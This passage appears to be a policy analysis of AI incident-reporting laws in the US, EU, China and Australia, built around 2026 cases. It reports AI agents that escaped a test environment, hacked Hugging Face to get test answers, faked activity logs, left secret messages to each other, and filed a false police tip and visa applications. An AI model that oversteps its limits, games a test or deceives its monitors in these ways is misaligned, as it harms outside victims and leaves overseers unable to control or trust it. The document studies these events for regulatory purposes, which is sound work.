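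The dates also show that much of the developers' silence before July came from not knowing about the incidents, which Dye's model allows for. Anthropic did not learn of its earliest incident for about three months, and Google did not learn of its own for about two. A law that required developers to report only the incidents they knew about would have produced no reports from either company before late July.

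### What followed for each developer

Fortune (2026) reported that within three days of OpenAI's announcement, AI executives were calling on the company to explain how the attack had happened, and its president, Greg Brockman, was avoiding journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still under way. OpenAI added details on July 28 and 29 and published its full technical report on August 26. It also brought in two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior, but limited what they could examine.

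California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the breach, in addition to the legislative hearing in August. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, but Mission Local reports that they had little success.

Outsiders also kept finding incidents that OpenAI had not announced, including the messages on wikis. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, from the Russian-language outlet The Insider, reports that OpenAI later admitted its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

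Anthropic volunteered far more detail than Meta or Google but was still criticized. Casar wrote to the company on August 10, received a reply on August 24, and on September 2 called the reply insufficient, complaining that Anthropic had not released its logs or said how often its models had acted outside their permitted limits in the past year. Anthropic had found the incidents through a voluntary search, and Casar wrote that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic pause development, citing their disclosures as evidence that they had lost control of their models.

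Meta received a Senate letter dated August 7, two days after it confirmed its breach. The letter, published by the Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester (2026), rejected misconfiguration as an excuse and called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. The most visible consequence for Google was bad press. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) said Google had "kept it quiet for months", though Google had known for only about seven weeks.

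The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the probe on September 30. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) says the probe was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosures cannot have started it.

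The White House reacted most sharply to the October cases. On the day Anthropic published its report, the Super Intelligence Force announced that the company had contacted it about "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The task force demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the public and make amends to those affected, and warned every developer that it would not tolerate late notification. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, citing Axios, notes that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

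The task force held its first official meeting on October 15. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. But MeriTalk reports that two days later its head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

Commercial harm is much harder to find. Anthropic filed for a planned stock market listing in October, the same month as its second round of disclosures, so the incidents had not stopped it from approaching investors. The clearest business disruptions were ones the developers chose themselves. OpenAI paused some development for two weeks, withdrew the unreleased model from research use and held back its largest planned training run. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests in July and restricted its models' internet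 access in October. These disruptions resulted mainly from the incidents rather than their disclosure, and a developer that fixed the same faults in secret would have faced many of them too.

### Whether going first cost more

OpenAI fared worse than the developers that disclosed after it, at least in how much attention it received from investigators. This is weak evidence that going first was the reason, because OpenAI's incident was also the most severe. Its models had broken out of a test environment by themselves, whereas the models in the Irregular cases had used access that someone had left open. Regulators would probably have taken more interest in the Hugging Face breach even if OpenAI had disclosed it last.

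OpenAI was also not fully a first mover, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public and reported it to the police. By July 21, OpenAI could either identify itself or wait for someone else to do so. Some of its later trouble came from incidents it had not announced, so the July disclosure did not cause that trouble, except to the extent that it encouraged researchers to look for other incidents.

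Anthropic and Google make a more informative comparison because both had used Irregular, both had models that reached real companies through the same kind of mistake, and both learned of it in late July. Anthropic published within a week and then faced hostile questions from Congress. Google waited about seven weeks, until a newspaper found out, and faced critical headlines. If those headlines were most of the harm Google suffered for its silence, then waiting did it little damage. That would be close to Ebert and Schneider's result that being caught may be no worse than having disclosed.

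But the companies' incidents also differed in severity. One of Anthropic's models carried on after recognizing that its target was real, while Google says its model stopped in all three cases. Congress may have found Anthropic's incidents more worrying. Google also confirmed its incidents after the public had already heard about several others, so its late disclosure may have attracted less attention than it would have in July.

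The evidence on whether disclosure became easier is mixed. Anthropic could commend OpenAI for publishing and then explain how its own incidents differed, including that they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's aims. Meta could describe its breach as similar to those that other companies had reported. OpenAI could do neither. Anthropic and Meta were competing over how readers would assign blame, as we would expect if readers judge one firm's failure differently from an industry-wide problem.

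Even so, Meta and Google did not volunteer anything. Google stayed silent even after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed, when the risk of standing out should have been low. Earlier disclosures seem to have made it easier to confirm an incident once a journalist had the story, but not to announce one unprompted. They may even have made disclosing more burdensome. Casar held up OpenAI's August report as a standard and asked Anthropic to commit to one of comparable depth, a kind of request that a developer doesn't have to answer if it has said nothing.

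The companies that had already disclosed incidents continued to do so. Anthropic expanded its search to less serious cases and reported in a September follow-up that two newer models still took harmful actions at "concerning rates" in a simulated version of one incident. OpenAI published its technical report and, according to Mission Local, called for SB 53 to be strengthened, although its leaders had opposed the broader California bill in 2024. A developer that has already attracted scrutiny may have less to lose from another report and more to gain from a law that puts its rivals in the same position. But these are only two companies, and their behavior could equally reflect their differing attitudes to openness or the greater pressure they were under.

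There is some sign that candor is rewarded, which might offset these costs. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, though OpenAI chose the quotation for its own announcement. The October cases suggest the opposite. Anthropic reported mostly harmless form submissions to the government, and the White House publicly rebuked it the next day. The government was one of the victims, the task force was five days old and the police had just complained about delay, so the reaction may be a poor guide to how officials would treat a prompt report. But a developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to mention a minor incident.

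There is no way to compare the developers that disclosed incidents with those that had incidents and never disclosed them, although that is the most important comparison. Irregular did not name the "relevant labs" it had notified, so outsiders can't check whether all of them came forward. Researchers found some of OpenAI's unannounced incidents because its agents had left traces on public websites. An agent that enters a private system may leave no traces that outsiders could find, and even the victims in Anthropic's incidents had missed the intrusions into their own systems.

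## Deciding which developers must report

A reporting law removes the disadvantage of going first only among the developers it binds. Suppose a law requires only four of the five developers in the earlier example to report. The fifth gets 12 if it stays silent and 10 if it volunteers a report. Each of the other four receives three reports instead of four, worth 9 rather than 12. Their cost of reporting probably also rises above 2 each, because customers can move to the fifth developer, which has nothing on record. If the law bound only one developer, that developer would end up at −10, the same as a lone volunteer.

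Gaps in coverage were not the reason firms stayed silent about incidents in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are almost certainly all large frontier developers, and Cal OES's objection to treating the Hugging Face attack as reportable was about the event rather than the firm. Coverage will matter more as other firms build capable models and more agents run outside the developers' own systems.

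### Computing power and revenue

The three state laws use the same two thresholds. The 10^26 operations that make a firm a frontier developer include a model's original training, fine-tuning and other later changes. Under SB 53, as published by the California Legislature, a firm becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. But a reportable incident must involve a frontier model, which the law defines as one that "was trained" above that threshold, so it is unclear whether a model that escapes early in its training counts.

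The $500 million revenue test is based on the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. A laboratory owned by a high-revenue company can therefore count as large even if it sells nothing itself. An independent start-up whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 will not count as large until 2028.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places this duty on all frontier developers, but even careful summaries are inconsistent about it. The law firm Davis Polk, for example, assigns the duty to all frontier developers in one passage and to large ones in another. All frontier developers must also publish basic facts about each new model and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

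Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize their risk assessments for the public, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. New York and Illinois also require them to file ownership details and pay for administering the law, and Illinois adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version published before the governor signed it, delays the framework requirement until 2028, but not incident reporting.

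In all three states, only large developers can be fined for failing to report. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it, so *F* in the worked example is zero. The state may not know that the developer exists, because New York and Illinois register only large developers and California has no register. An employee could still alert the authorities. California and Illinois protect safety staff who do so at frontier developers of any size, but New York's law does not.

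California's lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That is a good reason to exempt them from writing a detailed safety framework, but a weaker reason to exempt them from fines for hiding an incident, since a report needs only a date, a short description and an explanation of why the incident qualifies. The Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it may then need to pass another law.

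From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the thresholds. It must consider whether a firm can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. Developers plan their training runs, so they can predict whether they will cross a computing-power threshold, but outsiders can't easily check because only the developer knows exactly how much computing power it used. Such a threshold also doesn't measure what a model can do, so as training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models below it. California and Illinois encourage reports about those models but don't require them.

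### The European test

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its reporting duty to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mainly means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as how many people use it. The European test is therefore more adaptable than the American one, but its outcome is harder to predict for a developer near the threshold.

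The Act sets no revenue threshold for this duty and does not exempt open-source models from it. The duty also applies to foreign providers that place models on the EU market. It may not cover a model that the developer has never released. The state laws, by contrast, apply based on who trained the model, and they require developers to report whether an incident involved internal use.

A firm that has not signed the Code of Practice must still report serious incidents and show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. It does not have to meet the Code's fixed deadlines, which range from 2 to 15 days depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. Instead, the Act requires it to report "without undue delay". According to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, firms outside the Code may receive more requests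 for information. Meta announced that month that it would not sign. A firm that does not sign has more flexibility over deadlines, but it cannot cite the Code to prove that it reported quickly enough.

### Four firms

A large US developer has the most duties. In 2027, it will have to notify Cal OES, DIGIT and two offices in Illinois of a critical safety incident, and report a serious incident with a model on the EU market to the AI Office. There is no federal AI statute to require a report, and the state laws do not require the developer to tell the victim, its rivals or the public. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency, so a contract with strict secrecy terms might prevent the developer from reporting an incident to California.

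An independent laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales must file the same state incident reports once it crosses the 10^26 threshold, but it faces no fine for withholding them. If it has not released a model, it probably does not have to report to the EU. Such a laboratory might have a highly capable internal model and little legal reason to disclose an accident with it. It also has no customers to lose by reporting, though it may worry about its investors.

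A Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may fall below the American threshold but above the European one. If it crosses the American threshold of 10^26, New York's law applies once the model operates at least partly in the state, which is likely soon after a public release. California's law has no comparable geographic limit. Either state would probably struggle to collect a fine from a firm with no American offices or assets.

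Even a developer willing to report may not know that its open-weight model has caused an incident, because it doesn't see the logs on other people's computers. This applies to American open-weight models too. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore argue that reporting should extend along the whole chain of firms that supply and deploy a model. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Fine-tuning someone else's open-weight model does not seem to make a firm a frontier developer, since the state definitions refer to the computing power the firm itself used.

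A company that runs agents on another firm's model does not have to report incidents under the state laws or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, however much damage its agents do. The model's developer must report qualifying incidents it learns about, but the company running the agents often has the best evidence. That company can use the states' portals as a member of the public, but the states have to review only developers' reports.

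Testing companies are in the same position. Irregular knew in late July which developers' models had reached real companies through its test environments. If it trains no frontier models, the state laws would not require it to report even a critical safety incident.

Matias and Zhang suggest judging risk by an agent's autonomy, the setting in which it works and the tools it can use, rather than by computing power alone. These criteria would fit agents much better, but they also note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, so requiring every company that uses one to report could overwhelm a small state office. A more manageable rule might require companies to tell the model's developer about serious incidents and leave the developer to notify the authorities. That would still depend on the developer's willingness to report, and it would not help much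 with open-weight models, whose users may have no relationship with the developer.

### The federal proposals

Federal bills would change who must report, and some would also override, or *preempt*, state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

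In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require every developer above the 10^26 threshold to report critical safety incidents or face fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Under the state laws, smaller frontier developers can hide incidents without a penalty, and the bill would close that gap. It also drops the requirement of death or injury from two of the four reporting triggers in the state laws.

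The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory with no revenue would therefore have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework, an audit or a registration. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously.

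One weakness is that the official who administers the law could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill builds on a framework the company published in June. That framework would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A developer of such models with little revenue would therefore be covered if it spent enough on research, but a frontier developer below both thresholds would be exempt. The draft bill would also require registered outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

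| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | All developers above 10^26 operations | The largest developers, on the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework |
| Recipient | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general may opt in | Department of Commerce |
| Deadline | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | 72 hours for outside evaluators reporting imminent risks |
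| State laws | Overrides those on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure | Overrides some on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Status | In House committees in September 2026 | Private draft in November 2026 |
| Source | U.S. House of Representatives; Foundation for American Innovation; LegiScan | Baker Botts |

A separate proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, has stalled in Congress along with a bill on the oversight of advanced models, according to a commentary by the policy researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

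OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, 2026, Reuters reported. By then it had spent seven weeks answering questions about the Hugging Face attack, so it had an interest in rules that would also bind its rivals. Anthropic was in a similar position when it circulated its bill. Their support fits the prediction that developers that have already disclosed incidents will favor a mandate, though both may also want to replace several state laws with a single national one.

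### One federal rule or several state rules

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", as Representative Scott Peters calls it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A developer dealing with an emergency should not have to send slightly different reports to several offices. For now, though, the three states agree on the thresholds and the definition of an incident, and differ mainly in their deadlines and recipients. A fourth state with its own definition would make the complaint much stronger. California evidently sees some value in uniformity, since SB 53 overrides city and county rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

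A federal rule would also let one office receive every report and notice when several developers have the same flaw, as happened with Irregular's open internet connection. And the federal government is better placed than a state to deal with foreign developers.

The best argument for the state laws is that Congress has passed nothing, while California's law already applies and two more take effect within weeks. In December 2025, President Trump ordered action, including possible lawsuits, against state AI laws he considered excessive, but Davis Polk notes that the federal government had no incident-reporting standard to replace them. States can also correct each other's mistakes, as New York did when it set a deadline of 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

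Preemption would remove these laws even if the federal replacement turned out to be weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to overriding state safeguards and criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* is more favorable, and describes the bill as taking precedence over new state laws on the subjects it covers. The sponsors' summary reportedly also lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting channel, so a gap would open if the state duties ended first.

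Congress could get most of the benefit of a single report without preemption. New York and Illinois, like California, let a developer follow a designated federal reporting standard instead. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report. Illinois, as Morrison Foerster explains, also requires equivalent federal rules on catastrophic risk and independent audits, so a federal law that covered only incident reporting would not satisfy it. California and New York could decline to designate a federal standard, but they would have little reason to if it had a 72-hour deadline and broader triggers. If the federal law later lapsed or a court struck it down, the state duties would remain.

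### China and Australia

China already requires some AI companies to report to the authorities, but the duties mainly concern illegal content. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute described two sets of rules from 2023. One requires providers of generative AI services to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary, and report the incident and any misuse by users. The other requires companies that produce synthetic media to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and promptly tell the Cyberspace Administration of China. Neither is aimed at catastrophic accidents, so the rules might not apply if an agent broke into another company's servers without producing banned content, though general cybersecurity law could.

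Chinese developers may still tell their government more than these rules require. The developer Z.ai told the Institute that it had a 24-hour communication procedure and contacts at government agencies for specific kinds of risk. Lee and Hedlin describe a state that has broad powers over technology companies but divides responsibility for AI safety among several agencies, with no central authority. Some of these agencies lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or its logs. Lee and Hedlin doubt that either the Chinese or the American government gets the information it would need to make good use of the incident channel that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in September. Reports to the Chinese government also do little to reassure an American developer worried about being the only one to report,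 unless that government passes them on or makes them public.

Australia began considering mandatory incident reporting after an OpenAI agent gained access to government data. In November 2026, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites The Guardian. One recommendation is to consider requiring companies to notify the authorities of AI security incidents within a set time. These could include misbehavior by models and cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said Australia would create an AI safety regulator.

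The government has agreed to consider a reporting duty but has not settled on a particular one or enacted it. It still has to decide which companies the duty would cover. Thresholds based on computing power would cover OpenAI, but not necessarily an Australian company running agents on OpenAI's models. A duty based on where the harm occurs could cover both, and would suit a country that is more likely to be home to an incident's victims than to the developer responsible.

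## Defining the incidents that must be reported

A reporting law can remove the disadvantage of going first only for the events it covers. If a developer reports anything else, it does so voluntarily, and its rivals can lawfully stay silent. A vague definition causes a similar problem, because a developer with a borderline case can interpret the definition as not requiring a report, and it will expect its competitors to do the same.

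### The four categories in the state laws

New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, if death or bodily injury results. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.)
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
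3. Loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception by a frontier model against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the other three categories but omits this one. A compliance officer who relied on that summary would think that incidents were reportable only after someone had been hurt.

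A weight theft or loss of control counts as a reportable incident if it causes even a minor bodily injury. The threshold for catastrophic risk is much higher. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

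California's SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from combining a model with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A fall in a company's share price also doesn't count as property damage, according to the committee analysis in California Compute's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025).

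These definitions leave a serious gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury, when a report would be much less useful. Read literally, the 24-hour notice requirement doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft that has injured nobody is not yet a critical safety incident.

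### How lawmakers narrowed the definition

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of a mass-casualty or similarly costly harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

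SB 53, Wiener's next bill, was a compromise. A committee analysis in California Compute's *SB53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025) describes the bill's reporting mechanism as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". The definition that became law is narrower and leaves out most high-risk events in which nobody is hurt. The final law is broader in one respect, because it lowers the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50.

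New York started from a definition much like SB 1047's. In the version of the RAISE Act that the Legislature passed in June 2025, a "safety incident" included four kinds of event, provided that they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

- a model autonomously doing something no user had requested
- the theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
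- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. But a developer had to report evidence that the risk of such harm had grown, even if none had occurred.

Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the Legislature would amend it, and amendments in March 2026 aligned it with California's law. Her objection had some merit. An agent that installs a software package nobody mentioned has done something no user requested, and only the condition about increased risk would have kept developers from having to report thousands of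 such events to the state.

The Legislature won one concession on when developers must report. According to City & State New York (2025), they would have to report when they reasonably believe a critical safety incident has occurred, whereas California's law and Hochul's own proposal required a report only when one had definitely occurred. This should stop a New York developer from delaying its report until an internal investigation has removed all doubt. But it doesn't widen the four categories of incident, so the developer must still have reason to believe that every element of one of them is present.

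### The European and federal definitions

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

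The European definition is wider than California's in some respects. A single death is enough even if the model contributed only indirectly, so the death of someone who followed a chatbot's medical advice might count. Discrimination by an automated system could also count, as a breach of fundamental rights. But the definition has no category for deception, theft of model weights or escape, so an agent that breaks out of a test environment and harms nobody falls outside the Act's wording.

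The US federal guidance of October 2026 defines a control incident by the agent's conduct, whether or not it causes harm. The agent only has to take significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The National Law Review explains that the AI is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident in the legal sense. An event can be both, as when an escaped agent hacks another company. The guidance also gives examples that involve no hacking, such as contacting outsiders without permission, making unauthorized payments or moving physical machinery.

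An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them (a *prompt injection*), the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so this is not a control incident. The same applies if someone deliberately built a hidden trigger, or *backdoor*, into the model.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticizes this exclusion as a blind spot. A company whose files an agent has deleted will not care much whether the agent acted on its own or at a stranger's direction. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, defends the exclusion on the grounds that different causes may need different investigations. After a prompt injection, investigators look for the attacker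 and the weakness in the agent's defenses, whereas after an uninstructed escape they look at how the developer trained the model.

That is a good reason to record the cause, but not to exclude attacker-directed events from a reporting duty, since a developer often won't know the cause when it first discovers the damage. The agencies did not have to settle this because their guidance is voluntary and covers only one kind of incident. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says NIST is considering separate guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and for harm from misuse or malfunction. A legislature that copied only the October definition would leave those events out.

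### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test of hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. Under most of the definitions, it is fairly clear whether this incident must be reported.

| Definition | What the breach satisfies | What is missing or in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: access to weights | Nothing publicly known | No known access to a frontier model's weights, and no injury |
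| State laws: catastrophic harm | A cyberattack without human oversight, by agents that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| State laws: loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents | Death or bodily injury |
| State laws: deception | The agents faked logs in a test of something else | Whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk |
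| New York's 2025 bill | Actions nobody had requested, and a failure of controls | Whether this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm |
| EU AI Act | A malfunction of an AI system | Any of the listed harms; whether the Act covers internal tests |
| Federal control incident | Every element | Nothing |

Whether California should have received a report depended on the deception category. Its first element is deception against the developer. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met this element by bypassing their restrictions and using stolen answers. But they also considered a more innocent explanation, that the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. No public evidence at that point showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

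Better evidence came on August 26, when METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring, whatever the model's intentions. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring software rather than the company, but OpenAI ran the test, so the distinction seems weak.

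SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to those designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, so it is narrower than Mission Local suggests in describing the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation". OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that its designers had planned for an attack on a real company, so the exception probably doesn't apply. The exception might have applied if OpenAI had described the exercise as a general test of whether its agents would misbehave. A developer can make the exception cover many incidents by defining the purpose of its tests broadly.

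The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to establish. Arnold and Llerena point out that nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited, so the breach fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. They add that autonomous hacking skill raises the potential consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models. If every such improvement counted, this element would not exclude any incidents.

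One could reasonably argue that the breach demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe than the developer had believed, even if the attack did little damage. The statute lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could come about, and the breach involved both. About 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, despite controls meant to keep them off the internet. But the law doesn't define a baseline for "increased", which could mean compared with the previous model, with the developer's own estimate, or with the risk before the incident.

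Cal OES told legislators that the breach was not reportable before METR published its evidence about the logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't answer the argument that this incident also involved deception. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state definition.

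A developer could probably have reached either answer in good faith. Arnold and Llerena object to a law that makes reporting depend on this kind of judgment, because a developer may need a full investigation to determine whether an agent was deceptive or whether the risk has grown. A report is supposed to prompt that investigation, so the duty to file it shouldn't depend on the findings. The public learned about the faked logs only because OpenAI chose to let outside researchers in.

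The European case is unclear. European Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials did not say whether the companies were legally required to do so.

The Act's wording gives weak support for a duty to report the attack. The breach killed nobody, and Hugging Face contained it without any sign of irreversible disruption. The attack might have infringed fundamental rights if the datasets the agents reached contained Europeans' personal data, but there is no public evidence that they did. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the attack. The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, which would cover the attack, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance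 is not binding.

OpenAI had also signed the Code of Practice, which sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and so evidently treats them as serious incidents. That may best explain its notice. If so, OpenAI gave notice to meet a commitment it had chosen to accept, which is less binding than a legal duty but leaves less discretion than a purely voluntary disclosure.

Whether the Act covers the test is also disputed. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions, and that experts therefore doubt it applies. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves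 the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The exclusion is also harder to invoke for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe.

The AI Office considered the companies' first accounts insufficient and asked both for more information. It has not found a violation, according to Hardwareluxx. OpenAI also reported an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki that they had permission to read but not to edit. They posted about 18,000 messages there, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. That incident fits the Act's list of harms even less well than the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI seems to have been reporting to Brussels more readily than the Act's wording requires. The Commission's reporting template may have encouraged this, since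 it makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### Three ways to draft a trigger

A lawmaker can base the reporting requirement on harm, on the type of event, or on what the event reveals about risk. The state laws mix all three, sometimes within one category. For example, theft of model weights is a listed type of event, but it must be reported only if it injures someone.

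A trigger based on **harm** is the easiest to apply when the harm is obvious. Developers usually can't dispute whether someone died, and courts have long experience deciding what caused an injury. But the report comes too late to prevent the harm, and Arnold and Llerena point out that if only mass deaths and enormous losses must be reported, the government will already know about them. A harm trigger would have missed every developer incident disclosed between July and October 2026, unless its threshold for property damage was low.

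A low reporting threshold could produce too many reports. If any harm counts and an indirect link is enough, a developer with hundreds of millions of users might have to file a report whenever someone who had talked to its chatbot was hurt. Most of those reports would be about ordinary consumer products, and staff looking for signs of a dangerous escape would have to read through them.

**Type of event.** A law can instead list events such as weight theft, escape from a test environment, unauthorized access to someone else's system and tampering with logs. An engineer can usually recognize these events from the logs within hours, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. That makes a list the best of the three approaches for overcoming the first-mover problem, because each developer can predict what its rivals will have to report. The FRONTIER Act partly adopts this approach by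 dropping the injury requirement from two of the state categories.

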